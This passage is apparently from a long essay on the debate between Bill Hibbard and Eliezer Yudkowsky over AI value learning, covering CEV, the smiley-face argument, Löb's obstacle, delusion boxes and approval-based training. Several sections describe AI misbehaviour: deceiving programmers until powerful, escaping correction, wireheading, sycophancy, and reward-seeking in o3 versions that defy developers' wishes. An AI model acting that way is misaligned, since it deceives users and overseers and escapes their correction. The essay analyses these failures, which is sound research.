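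The government silenced Davida for about two months, but it backed down and did not take over his work. Hibbard noted that officials had since more or less given up trying to suppress cryptography research. The case still supports his broader expectation that security agencies will try to control work that threatens them, and a superintelligence would threaten them far more than an encryption device. But the order took six months to arrive, which would be far too late in the hard takeoff that Yudkowsky feared.

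### Predicting wishes and improving them

Hibbard still thought that intelligence needs reinforcement learning, which brains and evolution both depend on, and he thought SIAI assumed otherwise. In fact, Yudkowsky listed "reinforcement criteria" among the things the programmers would have to choose. He did not say what those criteria should be, so Hibbard's old question about the young AI's values remained open.

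Hibbard's larger complaint was that extrapolation belongs to a theory of intelligence. He argued that prediction is the essence of intelligence and that any intelligent machine will project its values into the future. Without this confusion about extrapolation, he thought, CEV looks much like his own plan to reward a machine for long-term human happiness. He also saw a similarity in the weighting, since he wanted unhappiness to count for more than happiness.

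This argument treats two tasks as one: predicting what people will want, and working out what they would want under better conditions. Later events can test the prediction, but the second task requires someone to decide what makes conditions better. Suppose an addictive drug is about to reach a town. A good forecaster might predict that in ten years most of the residents will want the drug more than anything else. If the same residents understood addiction now, they might want nobody to sell it. Both answers can be correct, and making a machine more intelligent doesn't settle which one it should act on. Arbital gives a similar reason for not simply asking an AI what civilization will think in a thousand years. By then everyone might have "accidentally blissed themselves out" while trying to modify their own brains.

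Yudkowsky would have accepted part of Hibbard's point. He wanted to define the question so that it had a factual answer, which ordinary intelligence would be enough to find. But the choice of question still matters, and Hibbard's machine would answer a different one. If the drug kept people happy for life, Hibbard's machine might count the town as a success.

Hibbard did identify one advantage of his own plan. He read CEV as computing an answer in advance, whereas he wanted the machine and humanity to keep interacting, which would let people complain about things that no model of them had predicted.

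### Screams and final states

Yudkowsky had also allowed for complaints. "If we scream, the rules change," he wrote, and if the AI could foresee the scream, it would change the rules beforehand. Hibbard thought this inconsistent, because in the same document Yudkowsky had ridiculed AIs that learn from human smiles, saying they would fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard asked why SIAI's system could reliably recognize human emotions when other systems could not.

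The comparison is not quite fair, because an AI can recognize an emotion without having that recognition as its goal. In CEV a scream would be evidence about what people want, and most of the screams in question are predictions of future moral horror, which can't be recorded. But Hibbard was right that SIAI had not explained how its system would identify people or their wishes. Yudkowsky warned that a procedure called "volition-extrapolating" may not extrapolate volition, and that it might instead replace Fred with a potted plant and interpret the waving of the leaves.

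Hibbard next objected that CEV assumes a "final" state of humanity, although history suggests that further progress is always possible. He seems to have misread the two passages he cited. In one, "final" describes a procedure that has finished rewriting itself, and in the other, the outcome that a Last Judge would inspect. Yudkowsky did not expect people to use CEV forever, and hoped it would give them "a breathing space to grow up". Hibbard could have made a stronger objection to another passage, where Yudkowsky speculated that the first extrapolation might impose a bill of rights "forever, even if we change our minds later".

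### Gödel, Penrose and Löb

SIAI also hoped to prove that an AI's goal would survive the AI's changes to itself. For this purpose, Yudkowsky (2005) defined Friendliness in *Technical definitions of FAI* as an invariant (a property that stays the same) that a self-improving optimizer can be proven to obey. The AI would verify its own code, and the proof would allow for hardware faults such as a single flipped bit.

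Hibbard replied by citing Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Any consistent formal system that is strong enough for arithmetic and whose axioms a computer could list has true statements that it cannot prove. He also cited the physicist Roger Penrose's argument that a machine based on such a system must be less capable than humans. He concluded that a provably safe AI would probably be less capable than humans too.

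Gödel's theorem doesn't imply that any particular invariant is unprovable. For example, a program that starts at 0 and keeps adding 2 will always have an even number, because 0 is even and adding 2 to an even number gives another even number. That is a complete proof, and the incompleteness of arithmetic doesn't affect it. Some programs have properties that nobody can prove, but engineers can choose to build one whose important properties can be proved. Whether anyone can define a goal like CEV precisely enough to prove things about it is a separate and probably harder problem.

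Penrose argued that mathematicians can see the truth of a statement that a given system cannot prove, so their minds cannot be such a system. Most logicians and philosophers who have studied the argument reject it. The statement is true only if the system is consistent, and people have no general way of seeing whether a complicated system is consistent. They can show that consistency would make the statement true, but the system can prove that as well. Even if Penrose were right, a machine that missed these statements could still outperform people at chemistry or war. Hibbard also assumed that a machine must be based on the formal system in which someone proves things about it, but an engineer can prove that a lift never moves with its doors open even though the lift does no mathematics.

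However, Yudkowsky wanted his AI to prove things about itself, and Löb's theorem, which is related to Gödel's theorem, makes that difficult. In 2004 he had called keeping a goal stable through self-modification "relatively straightforward" in theory, but in 2013 he and Marcello Herreshoff described a serious obstacle in "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle".

Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove from a set of axioms, T, that an action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. It can't foresee every proof that the successor will find, so it needs a general guarantee that whatever T proves is true. Löb's theorem rules this out. Writing □P for "T proves P", the theorem states:

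If T proves (□P → P), then T proves P.

If T could prove its own reliability for every statement, including "0 = 1", then by Löb's theorem it would prove that 0 = 1, which no consistent system does. The AI can approve a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor can only approve a still weaker one, and so on. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle but considered the underlying problem only partly solved. Hibbard was therefore right to suspect a problem of this kind, though his argument did not establish it. The obstacle also does not make a machine less capable than humans, who cannot prove their own reliability either.

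### Yudkowsky's later qualifications

A search of the SL4 archive found no direct reply from Yudkowsky to this critique, though one may exist. Yudkowsky (2006) did reply to Hibbard on the list the following June, in *Two draft papers*, but that reply was about a chapter on AI risk.

Yudkowsky had warned in 2004 that he might scrap CEV within a year. He kept it as an ideal but stopped recommending it for a first attempt. According to Arbital, the first advanced AI should probably perform only the limited tasks needed to get humanity out of immediate danger, and CEV might be a goal that everyone could accept for the second. In MIRI's 2022 *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky called CEV "unworkable" on a first try because what the AI would have to learn is "too weird and complicated". He thought the main alternative, an AI that lets people correct it, also looked unworkable, though less so.

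In 2023 Yudkowsky added another concession to the Arbital page, which had suggested combining people's wishes through Nick Bostrom's idea of a parliament, so that minorities could use their influence on whatever mattered most to them. Thomas Cederborg had found a flaw in Bostrom's original version, in which a random member becomes dictator if the members fail to agree. Suppose 1 per cent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell would be 100 times as bad as a good future would be good. For the other 99 per cent, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01. They would do better to give the malicious 1 per cent all the resources in return for a promise to do no harm. Yudkowsky agreed, and wrote that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a problem, "potentially including Eliezer", was not smart enough to implement CEV, and that humans of ordinary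 intelligence probably shouldn't attempt it, even with a long time to deliberate.

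## The smiley-face argument and its later history, 2003 to 2026

### Tiny mannequins

Hibbard's draft regulation of 29 May 2003 allowed powerful learning machines to start with only one value, human happiness, as judged by a trained recognizer. Yudkowsky replied the same day that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy this value, as would "euphoride", presumably a drug that causes bliss. He added that the AI would appear to work until it could physically replace people with mannequins and expected to win the resulting fight.

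A weak machine can get smiles only by pleasing people. In any test that people could safely run, a machine that values happiness would therefore behave just like one that values whatever its recognizer accepts, so an inspector could not use such tests to tell them apart.

Hibbard answered the next day that only a "tight stimulus-response loop" would settle for mannequins. He argued that an intelligent mind would build a model of the world that equated happiness with family life, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness and drug addiction. He wrote that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

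But Hibbard already cares about his wife, and the sound is only a sign of how she is. In his design, the recognizer's output is itself the reward. A better model of the world would help the machine predict what produces that output, and might show that mannequins produce it with fewer resources than people do. Hibbard also complained that one could use the argument against any value defined in observable terms. He was largely right, and Yudkowsky's alternative, collective volition, leaves the AI to work out what people want.

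### The 2008 chapter and the tank story

In June 2006 Yudkowsky asked several mailing lists for comments on a chapter about the risks of AI, which Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) published in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The chapter describes two ways to fail at Friendly AI. In a philosophical failure, the builders try to build the wrong thing, such as an AI that imposes communism because they believe communism makes people happy. In a technical failure, the code does not do what the builders think it does. His example of technical failure was Hibbard's 2001 design, which he quoted at length.

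He explained the problem with a story about the US Army. Researchers had 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained a neural network on half of each set, and it then classified the other half perfectly. The Pentagon tried the network on its own photographs, and it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognize the weather.

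Yudkowsky warned in a footnote that the story might be apocryphal, and it probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions that contradict one another. In some the network learned the time of day, and in others the tanks were American and Russian. The story likely began at a conference in the 1960s, where the computer scientist Edward Fredkin suggested that a tank-detecting network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. The tank story is the most famous example of this kind of error, but a better-attested one comes from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. A friend had trained an early neural network to distinguish Bach's chorales from those of conservatory students, and Minsky noticed that the notes in one corner of the page were enough to tell them apart.

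Yudkowsky then asked whether a network that had learned to recognize smiling faces would also accept a tiny picture of a smiley-face. If a superintelligence used that network to define its goal, he asked, "would the galaxy end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces?" During development the AI can get smiles only by doing what its makers ask. Once it has its own nanotechnology, it can manufacture the tiny pictures instead, and by then it may be too powerful for anyone to correct.

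Yudkowsky expected readers to object that the AI would surely know its makers had not meant this. He answered that "the code is the AI," not something the makers hand to the AI for review. A program might care about its makers' intentions if they could work out how to program it to, but he found no such mechanism in Hibbard's proposal.

Yudkowsky told Hibbard that he had singled him out because the passage came from "a peer-reviewed AI journal". But the 2001 piece appeared in a computer graphics magazine, and Hibbard called it a "column". He wrote regularly for this column, VisFiles, and invited guests to contribute. In his last one, *Goodbye* (Hibbard, 2003), he thanked three colleagues for "editorial support". Referees therefore probably did not review the 2001 piece. This does not affect whether the design would work, but it weakens Yudkowsky's reason for choosing that passage over Hibbard's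 later papers.

### The exchange of June 2006

On 5 June Hibbard objected that he had never proposed using networks like the army's. He argued that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, recognizers would be more accurate than people, and tiny smiley-faces would not fool them. In his published response, *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he called Yudkowsky's assumptions contradictory because they described an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley-face from a human face.

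Yudkowsky answered on 12 June that telling two things apart is different from classifying them as we wish. Any computer can tell a smiley-face from a human smile, because the images are different strings of 1s and 0s. But nothing in either image determines whether it should count as a smile. An AI might be trained on three human smiles, labelled "plus", and some dogs, cats and boats, labelled "minus". If it later encounters smiley-faces, it can classify them as "plus" or "minus", and either choice fits every label it has seen.

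Labeling some images does not determine how a program will classify the rest. For example, an image of three pixels, each black or white, can take 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 forms. Each form can be classified as a yes or a no, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to classify all eight. If a trainer labels five of the images, 2³ = 8 of those classifications still agree with all the labels. For each of the three unlabeled images, four of the remaining classifications give a yes and four give a no. The program's choice then depends on its inductive bias, its built-in preference for some rules over others, such as simple rules over complicated ones.

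But people face the same problem and mostly solve it. A child who has seen twenty dogs will usually agree with her parents about the next one. On 15 June Hibbard made a similar point, that people depend on agreement about classifications to understand one another, and that nearly everyone agrees a molecular smiley-face isn't human. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent mind would come to agree too, if it learned classifications by being rewarded for agreeing with humans.

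In 2004, Hibbard proposed a new design in *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research*, with two learning processes running side by side. One learns to recognize humans and their happiness, and gets a reward when the people it currently recognizes agree with it. The other learns how to behave, and gets a reward when the first reports that people are happy. On 7 June 2006, Hibbard said he now repudiated the hard-wired recognizer of 2001, although he wasn't sure it would inevitably have led to disaster.

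Yudkowsky saw no important difference between the designs. He suggested that instead of smiley-faces, the AI might make tiny molecular speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!"

The new design is better in one way, because people can correct the recognizer while the machine is still weak, for example by telling it that a nervous smile isn't happiness. But the recognizer also decides whose agreement counts. Suppose it consults 1,000 people and also accepts 10,000 talking devices as people. The devices can outvote the people ten to one, even on the question of who is human. Hibbard would reply that an intelligent machine wouldn't make this mistake, but the design gives the machine a reason to count the devices, because devices that always agree are a better source of reward than people who sometimes object.

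Hibbard also asked Yudkowsky to attack a stronger version of his proposal, with six conditions. One was that the machine should count dead people as maximally unhappy, which repairs the fault in averaging that Hibbard had noticed in 2001. In the earlier example of ten people, the unhappiest would count as 0 after dying, so the average would fall from 7.4 to 7.2 instead of rising to 8. Another condition was that the machine should recognize people and their emotions as accurately as any human. Yudkowsky dismissed all six as "Rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic". That was unfair as a criticism of the rule about deaths, but the condition about recognition assumes the point the two men were disputing.

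Yudkowsky kept the 2001 quotation and added the footnote he had promised. In the printed footnote, he reports that Hibbard denied that the tank analogy applies to reinforcement learning in general, and he cites both men's arguments. He leaves out Hibbard's main charge, that the AI is both brilliant and stupid. He also describes the two-layer system as Hibbard's model without saying that this system had replaced the design readers had just read about.

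### Understanding a value and caring about it

Yudkowsky's August 2008 blog post *Magical Categories* extended the argument from smiles to moral ideas. His example was Terri Schiavo, an American woman whom doctors kept alive for years after severe brain damage. He argued that pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach an AI whether ending her life support was murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so the people labelling the pictures would never have faced the question. He thought superintelligence would create many more such cases.

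Yudkowsky also argued that a perfect recognizer of smiles would not be enough, because a powerful AI could fix a human face in a permanent smile and make endless copies of it. The charge that the AI is stupid does not apply to this version, since the AI makes no mistake about what a smile is. But it is only a partial reply to Hibbard, who wanted the machine to value happiness and to use faces, voices and body language as evidence of it.

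One commenter called the smiley-faces "one of the stupidest possible examples", although he accepted the general point. He suggested instead an AI that makes everyone profoundly content by putting a drug in the water supply. This seems a better example, since people really would be content. It is also close to the euphoride that Yudkowsky mentioned in 2003. Another commenter noticed that an AI that wanted as many smiles as possible would gain very little from its programmers' smiles. Its main reason to behave well early on would be to deceive them until it could make smiles in bulk.

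Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, agreed in a comment that happy faces were too shallow a goal. But he thought intelligence requires the ability to form deep and reliable abstractions. A superintelligence might fill the world with happy faces if that was its goal, but not because it confused faces with happy people. "It's not that stupid," he wrote. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* makes a related objection to a scenario in which an AI rewires everyone's brain to be happy sitting in bottles of dopamine. It argues that most people would take such a plan as a sign of insanity, so it is odd to attribute it to a superintelligence.

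Another commenter asked Legg what would happen if the machine did not care about happiness. An agent can understand a value without caring about it. A fraudster, for example, may understand very well what his victims want, which makes him more dangerous. Rob Bensinger, who later worked at MIRI, argued in "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care" that the first self-improving AI might be clever enough to design a better AI before it understood human values. Its successors would understand them, but might already have a different goal.

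Legg had allowed for a machine with the wrong goal, so the replies do not refute him. They attribute the accident to the machine's builders, who would give it a goal they had misunderstood. This also resolves the contradiction Hibbard alleged, because a very intelligent machine can pursue a foolish goal if someone less intelligent chose it.

### Hibbard's admission and his new design

In September 2012 Hibbard acknowledged a different mistake. He wrote in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (Hibbard 2012) that a machine valuing people's long-term satisfaction would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He credited the AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey with describing the general problem. He still rejected the smiley-face argument, but called it "moot" now that he had admitted the true error.

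This error is worse for Hibbard's old design than the one he denied, because it would remain even if the machine recognized satisfaction perfectly. Yudkowsky had warned of it several times. In CFAI, an AI proposes to rewire its programmer's brain for maximum satisfaction, and the 2008 chapter has a similar example on the page after the smiley-face example.

Hibbard had meanwhile been working on a related problem. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had imagined a "delusion box", which lets an agent alter its own observations. Suppose an agent receives an average reward of 0.8 without the box and a reward of 1 with it, and is 95 per cent sure that the box exists. Using the box is then worth at least 0.95. By Ring and Orseau's reasoning, not using it is worth at most 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.05 = 0.81, so the agent uses the box.

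As a remedy, *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposed calculating the agent's reward from its model of the world instead of directly from its observations. Hibbard gave the example of his dogs, which were out of sight but which he believed were resting in the kitchen. He cared about the dogs in his mental model, and watching a film might change what he saw without changing what he believed about them. He showed with two examples that such an agent can avoid deluding itself. But its designers must still describe what they care about well enough for the agent to find it in a model it has yet to learn, and the earlier classification problem returns if they describe "people" badly.

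In the paper that replaced his earlier proposals, Hibbard, in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012), divided the work between two agents. The first only learns. It watches people and their surroundings while separate, human-level AIs talk to them, and then it reports the most probable model of what it has seen. If *h* is the history of observations and actions and *q* is a program that might explain it, the agent looks for the *q* that maximizes:

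P(*h* | *q*) × 4^(−length of *q* in bits)

This favours short programs that make the history likely. Hibbard proved that the first agent would report its model accurately and do nothing else, because its calculation gives it no way to gain from influencing the world.

The second agent acts, and it judges a possible future by consulting its model of each person as they were when the designers switched the agent on. The simulated person explores the future through an interactive display and rates it from 0 to 1. Suppose the agent considers drugging everyone so that they love living in bare cells. The drugged people would rate this future at 1, but their earlier selves might rate it at 0.05, so the agent gains nothing by changing them. It also gains nothing by creating new people who are easy to please, because their ratings don't count.

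The machine then adjusts the ratings with a function *f* that gives more weight to improving bad lives, and averages the results. Hibbard did not choose a particular function, but *f*(*u*) = (3*u* − *u*²)/2 would work. With this function, raising someone's rating from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.135 to their adjusted score, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 0.065.

Hibbard acknowledged that looking at a life is different from living it, and that human preferences do not fit neatly on a numerical scale. He thought the machine should relearn people's values periodically, as people changed and new people were born, but he warned that this could be risky. For example, the machine might learn values that its own actions had helped to produce. He was more confident that the machine would not cause human extinction, because he thought every sane person would rate it close to 0.

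That conclusion depends on the simulated people being accurate. A powerful machine would search a vast number of futures for the ones the simulated people rate highest, and might find one that they rate highly because of a flaw in the simulation but that the real people might hate. This is the smiley-face problem with a much better recognizer. Hibbard wrote that he could not prove that the design avoids all unintended behaviour.

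The paper won a prize from SIAI, where Yudkowsky worked. SIAI gave the award at a conference in Oxford in December 2012, for work that raised awareness of the dangers of AI and made technical progress on them (Hobson 2012, *Bill Hibbard Awarded Turing Prize*). In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, Hibbard (2019) wrote that the paper had been "largely forgotten". He felt partly vindicated by *Human Compatible*, a book by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, which also proposed machines that start out uncertain about human preferences and learn them from behaviour.

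### Training on human approval

Companies now train language models partly on human approval. Typically, people compare two answers to the same request, and a program learns from these comparisons to predict which answers people will prefer. The company then trains the language model to give answers that this program scores highly. Hibbard proposed the same sequence in 2001, with a recognizer of human reactions built first and then a learner that gets its reward from the recognizer. Companies also retrain the scoring program on new comparisons, and this practice is closer to his 2004 design.

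The resemblance has limits. Hibbard wanted to reward long-term happiness, whereas these people judge an answer they have just read. His machine would also keep seeking reward for as long as it ran, while a company can stop the rewards before it releases a model.

Approval has turned out to be an unreliable guide to people's interests. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it had made the model too flattering. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50 per cent more often than people did. In their experiments, people who discussed a conflict with a flattering model became more convinced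 that they were right and less willing to make peace. They still rated its answers as better, much as the child in Hibbard's example would have approved of missing the dentist.

Flattery shows that a model was trained on the wrong reward, but it does not show that the model pursues reward for its own sake. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) tested for such reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions acted more in line with what the grader would reward. This supports Yudkowsky's view that training can produce a machine that pursues the reward signal at the expense of what the signal is meant to represent, though it does not show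 how much safety training would help.

The evidence on whether an AI can understand such distinctions favours Hibbard and Legg. A current language model can easily explain why a molecular smiley-face is not a happy person, and it can discuss the Schiavo case as well as most people can. In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued in "Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument" that GPT-4 could already judge outcomes much as people do, and that this should count against MIRI's earlier pessimism. Yudkowsky replied that getting human values into an AI's predictions is different from getting them into its preferences, and that MIRI had always been talking about preferences.

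Yudkowsky's chapter supports him, since it rejects the idea that an AI will do what we mean merely because it knows what we mean. But *Magical Categories* supports Barnett, because it describes the real problem as "one of communication". The difficulty is how to convey the boundaries of a category like "good" when no set of examples can fully mark them out. Language models have learned far more about those boundaries from human writing than Yudkowsky's argument would suggest.

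A company could try to use this understanding directly, by training one language model to take actions that another rates as good. The model doing the rating would be a much better recognizer than anything Hibbard could have built in 2001. But a recognizer can do well on ordinary cases and still fail when something searches for its mistakes. Researchers have made images that look like static to people but that accurate image classifiers confidently label as animals, and a superintelligence would be far better at finding such images than the researchers were.
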